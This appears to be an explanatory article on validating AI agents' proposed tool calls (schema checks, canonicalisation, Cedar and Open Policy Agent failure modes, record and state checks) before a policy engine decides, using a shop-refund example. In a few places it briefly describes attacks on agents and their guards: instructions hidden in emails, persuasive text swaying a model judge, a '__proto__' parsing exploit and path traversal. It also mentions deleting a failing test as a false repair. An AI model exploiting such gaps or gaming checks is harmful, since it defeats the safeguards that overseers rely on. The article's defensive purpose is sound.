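# Checking AI-Proposed Actions for Structure and Plausibility Before a Policy Engine Decides

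## What is checked between a model's proposal and the policy decision

A language model produces only text. To issue a refund or move a meeting, it needs software that reads some of that text as an instruction and carries it out. Developers call the combination an "agent" and use "tool" for each operation the model may request. The model can misread what a user wants, make up an order number, or follow instructions an attacker has hidden in an email. So developers often add software between the model and its tools to decide which requests go through.

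The best-defined piece of that software is the policy engine, a program that applies written rules ("refunds up to $100") to a requested action and returns allow, deny or ask for approval. It decides whether the action is permitted. Two earlier checks cover whether the request has the right form and whether it makes sense given what the user asked for and what the company's records contain. An agent's request can fail either check and still stay within the rules.

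### From text to action

The full path has six stages: generation, parsing, structural check, plausibility check, policy decision and execution. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which describes a checking system called JevAct, notes that many agent loops skip the middle stages and execute a request as soon as the model produces it.

Before generation, the developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values a request may contain. The model then writes an action proposal, a structured request to perform one operation. According to *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models, the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a tool name and arguments in JSON, a common text format for named fields and values, and for most tools the developer's own application extracts the arguments and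 runs the code. Every check discussed here happens after the model outputs the proposal and before the code runs.

The application first parses the model's text into fields, and a structural check tests whether this succeeded and whether the result conforms to the schema. A careful application also canonicalises values, which means converting equivalent forms into one standard form, so that "#48213" and "48213" refer to the same order in every component. Without this step, one component can approve a value that the next reads differently.

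A plausibility check tests whether a well-formed proposal makes sense given the request, the records or the expected consequences. The policy engine then evaluates the proposal, and the action runs if the engine returns allow.

A validator is any component that accepts or rejects a proposal before the policy engine evaluates it. It makes a false acceptance when it lets a wrong proposal through and a false rejection when it blocks a right one. A check can also crash, time out or run out of attempts, and the designer has to choose what happens then. A system fails closed if it blocks the action whenever a check fails or cannot finish. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes such a system. A language model rates each request and a policy engine reads the ratings. If the rating does not parse, the software assigns the worst values on every scale and the policy engine denies the request. JevAct makes the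 opposite choice. It sends a doubtful proposal back to the agent with feedback, at most twice for actions that change data, and then lets the next attempt through unchecked so that a check can never block the agent forever.

### What the policy engine has to go on

Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, is a typical example. An application sends it structured data, the engine evaluates that data against its policies and any reference data it holds, and the application enforces the result. The result can have more than two possible values. For example, *Agentao* (2026) defines a permission function for agents that returns allow, prompt or deny.

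AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a policy engine for agents, and its *Policy Overview* uses a refund as an example. A gateway, which tool calls pass through, receives a token identifying the user and a tool call to refund $450 on order 12345. From these it builds a request with four main parts: the user, the tool, the gateway, and the tool's arguments. The example rule lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds under $500, so the engine returns allow. The request does not include the customer's words. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists the tool's input parameters as the only context an access rule can read, although AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* also mentions runtime facts such as the time of day.

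The model supplies the input parameters of a tool call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (Cedar is the language in which customers write the rules) explains that the model cannot hallucinate a customer's tier, which comes from the identity token, but that order quantities and product types come from the model's tool call. A sample rule in the article forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it also reads from the tool call. If the model supplies the wrong date, the engine correctly applies the rule to false information. *Agenra* (2026), on a formally verified system for authorising agents' actions, acknowledges a similar limit. A compromised directory can return the wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. The monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy.

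Some research systems give the policy engine more information. In *AgentCap* (2026), each request also carries a declared intent, such as paying a bill, and the policy can take account of where each argument came from. But the agent declares the intent, and the engine only tests whether it is among the purposes that the developer authorised in advance for that tool. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model reads the user's prompt before the agent starts work and writes a policy for that one task. A policy written from "refund order 48213" could name that order and no other. The engine can then take some account of what the user wants, but this depends on the model that writes the policy, and the stated aim is to deny calls that clearly fall outside the user's intent. With an ordinary, standing policy, the engine can establish that the rules permit an action, but not that it is the action the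 user wanted.

### One refund, wrong in four ways

In a hypothetical example, a customer asks an online shop's agent for a $42.50 refund on order 48213. The refund tool takes a five-digit order number, an amount in dollars, and a destination, which is either the original payer or store credit. Shop policy allows refunds of up to $100 to the original payer. Before the policy engine decides, the shop checks the proposal's structure against the schema. It then checks plausibility by looking up the order, confirming that it belongs to this customer, and comparing the amount with what the customer paid. The correct proposal (48213, 42.50, original payer) passes both checks, and the policy engine allows it.

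If the model writes "forty-two dollars and fifty cents" in the amount field, the structural check rejects the proposal because the schema requires a number there. The model can then easily try again.

Suppose the model proposes refunding the right amount, $42.50, on order 84213, which does not exist. The order number passes the schema check because it has five digits. The policy engine would also allow the refund, since the amount is under the limit and the money would go to the original payer. The lookup stops it by checking the order number against the shop's records.

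A proposal to refund $4,250 on the correct order is a more likely mistake than it looks, because it can result from entering $42.50 as cents in a dollar field. The schema accepts the amount because it is a number. The plausibility check rejects it because the customer paid only $42.50. The policy engine would also have denied it, but only because the amount exceeds the refund limit. A $95 refund on the same order would have been under that limit, so only the comparison with the order record would have caught it.

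Last, the model proposes refunding $42.50 on order 48231 instead of 48213, with two digits swapped. Order 48231 is a real $58 order by the same customer, on the same card. The number has five digits, the order exists and belongs to the right person, the amount is less than the customer paid, and the policy permits it, so the refund goes through. The customer gets the right amount, but it is recorded against the wrong order. Order 48213 still shows no refund, so a second request for the same money would also look valid.

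| Proposal | Structural check | Plausibility check | Policy engine, if asked | Class of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in words | Rejects | Not reached | Not reached | Malformed |
| Order 84213 | Passes | Rejects: no such order | Would allow | Well formed but not executable |
| $4,250 | Passes | Rejects: more than the customer paid | Would deny | Executable but implausible |
| Order 48231 | Passes | Passes | Allows | Plausible but wrong |

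The classes differ in what a validator needs to catch them. The schema is enough to catch a malformed proposal. Catching a proposal that is not executable requires the current state of the records, which can change from one minute to the next. Catching an implausible one requires a standard of what is normal or possible in the situation, and here the price paid provides one. Catching a plausible but wrong one requires knowing which action the user had in mind. In this example, a program could have compared the order number with the one in the customer's message, but not if the customer had written "the blue lamp" instead. The last three classes together make up the well-formed but wrong proposals, which pass the structural check but do not do what the user asked or the situation requires.

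In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured some of the harm such errors do. He intercepted the first tool call in simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks and replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as another patient's identifier or a date 180 days off. He compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. It rose from 26.3% to 71.0% among pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and had no validation failures. The agents seldom recovered, and in 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

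These numbers come from a single-author preprint that used simulated tools and models that are now old. Some of the substituted values, such as calendar events that did not exist, are more like order 84213 than order 48231. Since the experimenter planted the errors, the result shows the effect of a wrong argument once it is present, not how often models produce one.

### How AWS divides the work

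AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends several layers of checks, each with its own task, so it is a useful guide to what a documented deployment covers.

The layer that takes the least work, which AWS calls strict tool use, acts while the model generates text. It relies on constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token (a word or fragment of a word) that would break the schema. The model therefore cannot write an amount in words where the schema requires a number. According to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*, this layer can enforce types, closed lists of values, and formats such as dates and email addresses, but not minimum and maximum values or string lengths. The shop could use it to require the refund to be a number, but not to keep that number below 100.

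The next check is schema validation in the application, which AWS suggests placing inside the function that runs the tool. This step covers ranges, lengths and patterns. AWS also assigns it the cases that strict tool use misses: relationships between fields, constraints that depend on outside state, and values that the model has no way of knowing. A schema alone cannot handle all of these. It can require an order number to have five digits, but it cannot look the order up, so the developer has to write the code that would catch order 84213.

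Business rules, including the refund limit, are enforced at the gateway as Cedar policies. The company can change these policies without redeploying the tools. AWS offers a separate automated reasoning check for logical constraints that neither schemas nor simple comparisons can express. Its example is a date range whose start must come before its end.

These layers don't run in quite the order the guidance lists them. The gateway comes before the tool, so any schema validation inside the tool's function runs after the policy decision. The engine therefore decides on refunds before anything has checked that the orders exist. For order 84213, the function still stops the refund, but the log will show that the policy engine allowed a refund on an order that does not exist. If the rule requires human approval, a person may also spend time reviewing it.

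Order 48231 passes all of these checks. The remaining safeguard is human review, which AWS recommends for operations that write to databases, send email or move money. Like the policy engine, a reviewer who sees only an order number and an amount can't notice the swapped digits without the customer's message. AWS also warns that people tire of approving things when a company makes approval its main control. In June 2026 AWS added further screening to the gateway, announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). It covers prompt injection (instructions planted in what the model reads), harmful content and exposed personal or secret data, but not errors like two swapped digits.

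### Four views on what to add

Engineers and researchers disagree about which checks deserve the most effort. Some favor strict structural checks, because a tight schema rules out whole classes of error with little computation and gives the same answer every time. Others would compare each proposal with records, written rules and simulated outcomes, arguing that the facts that show an action to be wrong usually lie outside the model's text. A third group relies on a model judge, a second call to a language model that accepts or rejects the proposal, arguing that only something that reads ordinary language can weigh an action against what the user wrote. A fourth group would check provenance, the record of which source supplied each value, and allow an order number or a payee only if it came from a source authorized to supply it.

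## The case for strict structural checks

A structural check is fast and repeatable, and an attacker can't change its result with persuasive text. Suppose a customer's email contains the sentence "the manager has already approved this", and the model copies it into the amount field. A model judge might accept the sentence as evidence of approval, but the structural check rejects it because the schema requires a number there. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes guards built on a second model as easy to deploy but probabilistic, with no formal guarantee of safety.

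Supporters of strict checks also point out that invalid input can defeat a sound rule. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post for people who write Cedar rules, warns of this. The danger is greatest when a field is missing or has the wrong type. By default, if a rule needs a field that is missing, both Cedar and Open Policy Agent carry on without that rule, even though it may be the one that would have blocked the action.

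### From text to a checked proposal

The application should parse the model's text once, with a strict parser, and pass the resulting object to every later component. If two components parse the same text separately, they can produce different objects. A strict parser accepts only text that follows the JSON standard, while a lenient one may also accept comments, single-quoted strings or stray commas.

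Duplicate keys can cause two programs to read the same proposal differently. The JSON standard advises against repeating a key in an object, but it doesn't say what a program should do if that happens. Many parsers keep the last value and some keep the first. Suppose a proposal gives the amount first as 42.50 and then as 4250. If the policy engine's parser keeps the first value and the refund tool's parser keeps the last, the engine approves $42.50 and the tool pays $4,250. A parser that rejects duplicate keys prevents this.

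Checking fields after parsing isn't enough if the parser has already changed what they mean. One Cloud Please gives an example that attackers could exploit directly. An application lets users supply some of the data for a Cedar request but blocks any data that sets a field called `isAdmin`. The attacker puts `isAdmin` inside a key named `__proto__`, which in JavaScript refers to the object from which another object inherits its properties. A vulnerable version of json5, a popular library for a relaxed form of JSON, could turn that key into inherited data, which the application's test for forbidden fields could miss.

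The application then looks up the tool name in a registry, which lists the tools this agent may request and the schema for each. The name has to match exactly, because a program that picks the closest match might turn a misspelled request to refund one order into a call to a tool that refunds many.

With the right schema in hand, the application can check the arguments. A schema for the shop's refund tool might look like this:

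```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id":    { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{5}$" },
    "amount_usd":  { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 2000 },
    "destination": { "enum": ["original_payer", "store_credit"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_usd", "destination"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The order number is a string because it's a label, and storing it as a number would drop any leading zeros. The amount field's name includes its unit, so the model is less likely to enter cents. An `enum` is a closed list of permitted values. The last two settings matter because JSON Schema, the format used here, treats every field as optional and accepts unknown fields unless the developer specifies otherwise. An unknown field often means the model has misunderstood the tool. If the model writes `total` instead of `amount_usd`, a lenient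 validator ignores `total` and the amount is lost.

This schema is stricter than one that only requires the amount to be a number. If nothing in the shop costs more than $2,000, the structural check rejects the mistaken $4,250 refund without looking up the order. The $100 refund limit stays in the policy engine.

Some values pass all these checks but could still be written in several ways, so the application canonicalises them, which means converting them to one standard form. File paths often cause trouble. A rule that lets an agent read anything under `/reports/` may also allow `/reports/../payroll/may.csv`, because the text starts with `/reports/`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file that opens is `/payroll/may.csv`. The application should work out the real path before it sends the action to the policy engine.

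Dates need one format and a time zone. "03/04/2026" means March 4 to an American and April 3 to most Europeans, so a program should reject it instead of choosing a reading. Amounts need one unit. The shop might convert dollars to whole cents, because computers store many decimal fractions only approximately, but then every later component must also use cents.

Identifiers should also refer to the right type of object. In another of One Cloud Please's examples, a rule lets people redeem a ticket if the ticket's record has `active` set to true. Alice's ticket is inactive, but the application lets her supply the full identifier, including its type, so she submits the identifier of her user account. Accounts also have an `active` field, and hers is true, so Cedar allows the redemption. The post suggests accepting only identifiers that begin with "Ticket::", or having the application add that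 prefix itself.

A strict schema leaves the application fewer values to canonicalise. The refund schema rejects "#48213", so only one form of an order number reaches the engine. If the application rewrites a value, it should run the pattern and range checks again, because the engine and the tool will use the new value.

### Executing the same object that was checked

The checks are useless if the proposal changes afterward. The application might parse the original text a second time, fill in a default, or let the model revise an argument while a person is considering the request. To prevent this, the application makes the checked proposal read-only and passes that same object to the plausibility check, the policy engine and the tool. It can also store a hash of the proposal with the approval. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. Just before execution, the application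 computes the hash again and refuses to run the action if the two differ. The shop's records can still change in the meantime, for example if someone else refunds the same order.

Soteria, a system built by He and colleagues, keeps checking separate from execution. Before deployment, a model helps turn the company's written policy into logical formulas, which the researchers then check and correct by hand. For an airline, one formula requires the agent to confirm, before it cancels a reservation, that the customer hasn't flown any of it. Each tool also has a contract that sets conditions on its inputs and outputs. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number as output. For each task, a model writes a plan, and a program called Dafny tries to prove that the plan satisfies the formulas and contracts. The model may later depart from the plan, so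 a monitor also checks every tool call.

Soteria handles each call in two steps. In the first, INVOKE, it stores the tool and its arguments, with all variables filled in, as a pending action. In the second, CALL, it runs the pending action if the approval check accepts it. The rules for pending actions take priority over the rules that let the model produce more output, so the model cannot change the arguments between the two steps. If the check rejects the call, Soteria discards the pending action and returns the reason to the model. If the tool runs but its result breaks the contract, Soteria halts, because the proof about the plan relied on that contract.

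He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 airline, retail and file-handling tasks with four models. It broke none of the formulas they used to count violations. No other system they tried kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations for any model and set of tasks. Soteria's result is partly by design, since its monitor blocks calls that break those same formulas. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

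On the airline tasks, with verified plans but no monitor checking each call, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. With the monitor, neither committed any. Much of what the monitor checks, such as the order of calls, goes beyond a schema, but checking in stages would work just as well with a purely structural check.

Soteria also raised the share of tasks that agents completed without a violation, by between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative for each model and set of tasks. It didn't always raise the overall completion rate. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the file-handling tasks with no guard and 18.6% with Soteria, though more than half of the tasks the model completed without a guard involved a violation.

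### What policy engines do with missing or mistyped fields

Cedar evaluates each rule separately, and the result is true, false or an error. It denies the request if any "forbid" rule is true. Otherwise, it allows the request if any "permit" rule is true, and denies it if none is. A rule that produces an error has no effect on the decision. Errors occur when a rule reads a field that doesn't exist or, in some cases, has the wrong type. For example, a rule that looks for the tag "Private" in a photo's tags produces an error if the tags field doesn't contain a set.

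The effect on security depends on whether the failed rule permits or forbids. If a permit rule fails, there is one less reason to allow the request, which is usually safe. Cedar's *Policy examples* notes that a rule comparing departments can't give access to a user who has no department on record. If a forbid rule fails, it no longer blocks the request, and any permit rule that applies can let it through.

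Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any rule produces an error. They decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 rules might then start refusing everything because of a mistake in the 101st. Cedar reports the errors alongside its decision, and an application can act on them, but one that reads only "allow" or "deny" will miss them.

One Cloud Please describes how a prohibition can fail. One rule permits connections to every endpoint. Another forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless a field called `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The rule's author expects the application to set the field to false for connections from elsewhere, but the application leaves it out. The second rule then produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the first rule lets outsiders connect to the administrators' endpoint.

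The same thing can happen with a refund. Suppose the shop has one Cedar rule that permits its agent to issue refunds and another that forbids refunds over $100. A customer asks for a refund on a $900 order, and the model's proposal leaves out the amount. The missing amount causes an error when Cedar evaluates the forbid rule, so Cedar skips that rule. The permit rule still applies, so Cedar allows the refund. If the refund tool treats a missing amount as a request to refund the whole order, the customer gets $900.

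With the schema above, the application would reject this proposal before it reached Cedar, because the amount is a required field. The application would return an error naming the missing field, and the model would propose the refund again with an amount of 900. Cedar could then check the amount against the forbid rule, and it would deny the refund.

An amount in the wrong format can cause the same failure. A Cedar rule can convert text to a decimal value with the `decimal` function. According to Cedar's documentation, this function fails on "1234" because there is no decimal point. If the shop's forbid rule used it to read the amount, a refund of "900.00" would trigger the prohibition but a refund of "900" would not. Cedar's rule checker would warn the rule's author about this use of the function, but the engine would still run the rule.

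Open Policy Agent reaches a similar result in a different way. In its rule language, Rego, an expression that refers to a missing field has no value. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, such an expression is "undefined", even when it tests whether two values are different. The rule `deny if input.destination != "original_payer"` therefore fails to deny a refund with no destination, because the comparison is undefined. A policy author could write `deny if not input.destination == "original_payer"` instead, which denies the refund because `not` succeeds when the expression after it is undefined.

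A missing field can disable a prohibition even if the field is irrelevant to the decision. In an example from the documentation, a rule denies access to users outside certain locations and includes the username in its error message. The username is missing, so the function that writes the message fails and the rule produces no denial. Rego's newer way of writing such messages avoids this problem. By default, Rego also treats failures inside its built-in functions as undefined, although a strict setting makes them stop the evaluation.

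The two engines therefore treat a missing amount in much the same way:

| How the shop writes its $100 limit | Cedar | Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow refunds up to $100, deny the rest | Skips the permit rule and denies | The allow rule is undefined, so the default of false applies |
| Allow refunds, but forbid those over $100 | Skips the forbid rule and allows | The deny rule is undefined, so the refund goes through |

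A value of the wrong type can be harder to notice than a missing one, because the comparison may still return an answer. Open Policy Agent's *package ast* lists the "less than" operator as accepting values of any type. According to its documentation, Microsoft's *regorus 0.9.1*, a separate program that runs Rego rules, sorts null (JSON's explicit empty value) before all numbers and numbers before all strings. A null amount therefore counts as less than 100 in that program and would pass the limit in either row of the table. A tool that treats null as "the whole order" would then pay out $900. The schema prevents this by rejecting null, which isn't a number.

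A type mismatch is harder to notice in an equality test. If the shop stores a list of orders under investigation as strings and the proposal gives the order number as a number, the two never match, so a rule that blocks refunds on those orders lets them through. Styra's *rego_type_error*, from the company that first developed Open Policy Agent, explains that Rego's type checker can catch a comparison between a number and a string written into the rule itself, but not one that involves the incoming request unless the developer has given it a schema for the request.

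Rule authors can guard against many of these problems by writing limits as conditions on permission, testing whether a field exists before reading it, or having the application refuse any request that produced an error. Cedar can also check rules against a schema and warn about undefined fields and mismatched types. These measures are worth taking, but they rely on every author getting every rule right, and testing may not reveal a mistake. One Cloud Please gives the example of a rule that allows logins from the main site or, in an emergency, by a special account. The author misspells the field that identifies the special account. Cedar doesn't evaluate the second condition when the first is true, so the error appears only when someone needs the special account in an emergency.

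Checking the rules also can't guarantee that requests match the schema. A rule may correctly rely on a required amount, but a proposal can still arrive without one. A structural check on each proposal catches the missing amount for all the rules at once.

### Blocking malformed output during generation

Constrained decoding applies part of the schema while the model is still writing. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules describing every acceptable text. For the refund tool, the grammar requires the text to start with an opening brace, a field name from the schema in quotation marks, a colon, and a value of the right type.

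At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar. This list is called the mask. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. If the model gave token *t* a probability *p(t)*, and *t* is allowed, its new probability is:

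*p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)*

The software then picks a token from the new distribution, updates its position in the grammar and repeats the process.

Suppose the model has reached the destination field, where the grammar allows only "original_payer" and "store_credit". The model gives 60% to a token that begins "bank_transfer", 30% to one that begins "original_payer", 6% to one that begins "store_credit", and 4% to others. The mask removes the "bank_transfer" token and the others, leaving 36%. Rescaling the rest to total 100% gives about 83% (30/36) for the original payer and about 17% (6/36) for store credit.

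The result is a valid destination but may not be what the customer wanted. If the customer asked for a bank transfer, the best response is to explain that the shop doesn't offer one. The mask prevents this inside the proposal, and so turns an obvious error into a believable one. Developers can reduce this risk by adding an "other" value that sends the request to a person, or by letting the model reply in ordinary text instead of calling the tool.

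Even when constrained decoding works perfectly, the application still needs to validate the finished proposal. The software may not enforce every part of the schema. AWS's version, for example, wouldn't enforce the $2,000 maximum. The model may also reach its output limit halfway through an object, which leaves incomplete JSON even though every token was allowed. Some proposals may come from a model provider that doesn't support constrained decoding, or from an older version of the agent that uses last month's schema. The grammar also doesn't check whether an order number is the correct one, so it would allow 48231 in place of 48213.

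### Checking the proposal, then trying again

A validator that runs after generation can be very simple. *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Tool-DC, a system that helps models choose from a long list of tools. Tool-DC splits the list into smaller groups and asks the model to propose a call from each. The validator then checks that the tool exists, that the argument names match the schema with no required ones missing, and that every value has the right type. Tool-DC discards the proposals that fail, shows the model only the tools named in the remaining ones, and asks for a final call.

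Chen and colleagues removed each stage in turn to measure its effect, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with 20 tools. The full system produced the correct call 64.77% of the time. Without the validator, accuracy fell to 52.24%, slightly below the 53.54% that the model achieved with no special procedure. That is a large effect for such a simple test. The validator seems to help by removing tools for which the model could only produce a malformed call, as can happen when a group contains no suitable tool.

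This result may not apply more widely. Removing the validator lowered accuracy by 19.7 percentage points on synthetic tasks but only 5.3 on the hand-written ones, which may be closer to real requests. The model is also much weaker than those in current products, and every task involved a single step. The validator doesn't check ranges or lists of permitted values. In the paper's procedure, it doesn't check the final call either, so an application with real tools would have to add that check.

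Some developers use software that repairs malformed output automatically instead of asking the model again. Models sometimes wrap JSON in other text, add a comma after the last field or leave off the closing brace. A program can fix these problems faster than a second call to the model would, and the user never notices.

Repairing a proposal can introduce a value that nobody chose. If the model is proposing a $95 refund and reaches its output limit just after the 9, the repair program closes the braces and produces a refund of $9. If the destination was supposed to come next, the program may also fill in a default, and the result will pass the schema. Nothing in the finished proposal shows that the amount and destination came from the repair. Converting text to a number can also produce the wrong value, because "1.250" means one and a quarter in the United States and one thousand two hundred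 and fifty in Germany.

Removing a stray comma or the text around a complete object doesn't change any value, so a program can do it safely. Supplying a missing value or completing an unfinished one is much riskier. Defaults are acceptable when the application knows the right value, as when it sets `viaAdminNetwork` to false for a connection from elsewhere. They are also acceptable when they can only lead to a refusal, as with MetaPermit's worst-case ratings. A default refund amount meets neither condition.

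In other cases, the application should reject the proposal and send the model a specific error message, with a limit on the number of attempts. Soteria does this with its plans. In tests by He and colleagues of the version that builds plans from ready-made parts, 48.5% of the plans for the airline tasks passed verification on the first attempt and 95.6% passed within eight retries. Most of the failures in this version were syntax errors that the model could fix.

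When a model is asked again because `amount_usd` is missing, it may look up the right amount or make one up, and the schema will accept either. The error message should therefore tell the model to check the order or ask the customer if it doesn't have the amount.

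## The case for checking proposals against records, rules and simulation

Supporters of record-based checks want code to catch made-up amounts by comparing the proposal with facts the model can't change, such as the shop's orders, the logged-in customer's identity, or the action's simulated result.

The main argument for these checks is that they are independent of the model. If the model misreads an order number, its explanation of the refund will probably repeat the mistake, but the order database won't. Code can also give a reason for each verdict ("no order 84213"), which the model can act on immediately and an engineer can read months later. It always gives the same verdict for the same proposal and records.

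The checks range from a single database lookup to a full simulation. It makes sense to run the quick ones first, so that a refund on an order that doesn't exist never reaches the slower ones.

### Looking up the object

The simplest check is whether the thing the proposal refers to exists. The shop should search only the logged-in customer's orders, so that another customer's order number fails the check just as an invented one does.

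*Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to customer service at financial institutions. Its system, RouteBR, gives a model the customer's message, the recent conversation, a list of five services and a list of registered objects, most of which are exchange-traded funds (funds traded like shares). The model replies with one service and one object from the lists. It may identify an object by its exact code, name or alias, or by a clear reference to something earlier in the conversation. Otherwise it must answer "unresolved".

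Code then checks the reply in a fixed order:

1. The reply must be valid JSON, the service and object must be on the lists, and the service must accept that type of object. Advice, for example, takes a fund but not an account. If the reply fails, the model gets one chance to correct the format, but it can't switch to another service.
2. The code applies the company's rules to the current state, such as whether the customer has verified their identity.
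3. If the service needs an object and the model left it unresolved, the code asks the customer to clarify.

A request that passes goes to the service. Any other request leads to a clarifying question, a delay, a handoff to a person or a rejection. The model has no access to the rules or the current state, so it can't adjust its choice to pass the check. If the rules block the model's first choice, the code doesn't try its second choice.

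Cao and colleagues tested RouteBR on 200 main scenarios, and it reached the right outcome in 97.5% of them. A single model call that received the same rules and made the whole decision was right in 95.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version that didn't receive the rules was right in only 41.0%, even though it chose the right service in 94.0%. Its low score mostly reflects the missing rules.

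The advantage of code is clearer in the kinds of error that remain. Across the main scenarios and 80 others, the system should have stopped 166 requests. RouteBR let none of them through, and the model that had the rules let one through. RouteBR's zero is partly by design, because its code applies the same rules that the researchers used to decide which requests should stop. But a company that relies on code doesn't depend on its next model following the rules as well as this one did.

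The other 80 scenarios formed 40 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differed in a single fact, such as whether the customer had permission. The model that had the rules got both scenarios right in all 40 pairs, while RouteBR did so in 37. In the other three, RouteBR's code decided permission correctly, but its model had confused a request for account analysis with a request for information. Both services are on the list and accept a fund, so a lookup can't catch this error.

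None of the 1,000 runs in the main tests needed a correction from the list check. The model apparently never proposed an identifier that wasn't on the list, probably because the list was in its prompt. When the researchers treated every object as unresolved, RouteBR blocked all 22 requests that needed an object and should have gone through. This shows how much the system depends on identifying objects, but not how many errors the check prevents. The researchers also wrote synthetic test requests, based on patterns in one institution's requests, and made up the policies.

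### Comparing fields with each other and with the record

Two fields can each be valid and still not belong together. A cross-field rule tests the relationship between them. For the shop's refunds, it might look like this, with a new `kind` field that states whether the refund is full or partial:

```
order = find_order(proposal.order_id, session.customer_id)

if order is missing:
    reject "this customer has no such order"

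remaining = order.amount_paid - order.amount_refunded

if proposal.amount_usd > remaining:
    reject "too much: only {remaining} is left to refund"

if proposal.kind == "full" and proposal.amount_usd != remaining:
    reject "a full refund on this order is {remaining}"
```

The first test catches order 84213. The second catches a $95 refund on a $42.50 order and also stops the shop from refunding the same money twice.

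The third test catches the mistake that passed every earlier check, the refund of $42.50 on order 48231 instead of 48213. The customer paid $58 for order 48231, so $42.50 isn't a full refund. The test works because the proposal now contains redundant information, and a wrong order number makes it inconsistent. The shop could get a similar benefit by requiring the item's name. Similarly, payment card numbers end in a check digit so that a typing error usually makes the digits inconsistent.

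The rule misses errors that leave the fields consistent. If the model looks up order 48231 first and copies the $58 from it, all three tests pass. They also pass if the customer wants a partial refund and the model gets the amount slightly wrong.

### Comparing a value with past values

Some amounts have no record to match. If the shop lets its agent give credits as an apology for bad service, there is no price to compare them with. The shop can compare a new credit with earlier ones instead. One possible rule flags an amount *x* if:

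*|ln x − m| > k × s*

Here *m* is the median of the logarithms of past credits, *s* is the median distance of those logarithms from *m*, and *k* sets the threshold for calling an amount unusual. With logarithms, credits of ten times and one-tenth the usual size count as equally unusual. Using medians keeps a single past mistake from widening the range.

Suppose the median credit is $10 and half of all past credits are within a factor of 1.5 of that. If the shop sets *k* to 5, the rule accepts amounts within a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, of the median, so it flags credits below about $1.30 or above about $76. If the model enters a $10 credit in cents, the dollar field contains 1,000 and the rule flags it.

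A check for unusual amounts doesn't catch a $12 credit entered as $21. Nor does it catch someone persuading the agent to issue the same $50 credit ten times, unless the shop also limits the total. It does flag a $90 credit that a manager would gladly have given to a customer whose order had gone badly wrong. Because an unusual amount isn't necessarily a mistake, the shop should send it to a person instead of rejecting it.

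### Checking that conditions still hold

Other proposals are right only while certain facts remain true. A hotel booking that made sense when the model planned a trip may be pointless an hour later if the airline has cancelled the flight. In Chang and Geng's *Mnemosyne* (2026), each proposal includes the assumptions it depends on, and code checks them against current records.

Mnemosyne logs every change it accepts and never deletes an entry. It computes the current state by replaying the log, skipping entries that later ones have cancelled or replaced. A proposal contains the operation, the records it depends on, its assumptions, the area where it could conflict with other proposals, and a key that prevents duplicates.

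In Chang and Geng's example, a model proposes booking a hotel for a trip. The proposal relies on flight F1 and assumes that the airline has confirmed it. The records show that it has, no other proposal would book lodging for the same trip, and the key is new, so Mnemosyne accepts the booking. Another proposal has the same form but relies on flight F2 being confirmed. The records show that the airline has cancelled F2, so Mnemosyne rejects the booking, logs the reason and leaves the trip as it was.

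The component that makes this decision is called the admission gate. It works through these steps:

1. Parse the proposal and check its duplicate key and conflict area.
2. Read the current state, ignoring proposals that the gate rejected or hasn't yet accepted.
3. Apply the application's rules, including the comparison of assumptions with current facts.
4. If the proposal is meant to repair a fault, check that it fixes the fault or leaves the evidence of it in place. Deleting a failing software test, for example, doesn't count as a repair.
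5. Queue or reject the proposal if it conflicts with another one.
6. Add the change to the log, or record why the gate refused it.

In the last step, the gate locks the affected records and checks again that everything the proposal depends on is still valid. Otherwise, two agents handling the same order could both see that nobody has refunded it and both send the money. The lock makes the second agent wait, and its check then finds the first refund.

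The model supplies the assumptions, so it could leave one out. If the hotel proposal didn't mention a flight, the gate would have no flight to look up. The application should therefore specify which dependencies and assumptions each operation must include.

The gate can also detect omissions from a plan. In another example, a delayed flight leads a model to reschedule a family's Thanksgiving. The new schedule is well formed but assigns nobody to pick up Grandma. Mnemosyne had already accepted her pickup as an obligation, so it rejects a plan that silently drops it. A check of the new schedule alone would have no record of that obligation to compare it with.

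Chang and Geng tested Mnemosyne's gate with Temporal, a popular program for running long sequences of tasks. They gave Temporal a schema check, a check on permitted changes of state, protection against duplicates and a self-check by the proposer. They ran one valid proposal and three well-formed but harmful ones, including a plan that relied on outdated facts. Temporal accepted all four. With the gate added, it accepted only the valid one. The researchers chose these cases to match the gate's rules, so the test shows that ordinary checks can miss such errors, but not how often the errors occur.

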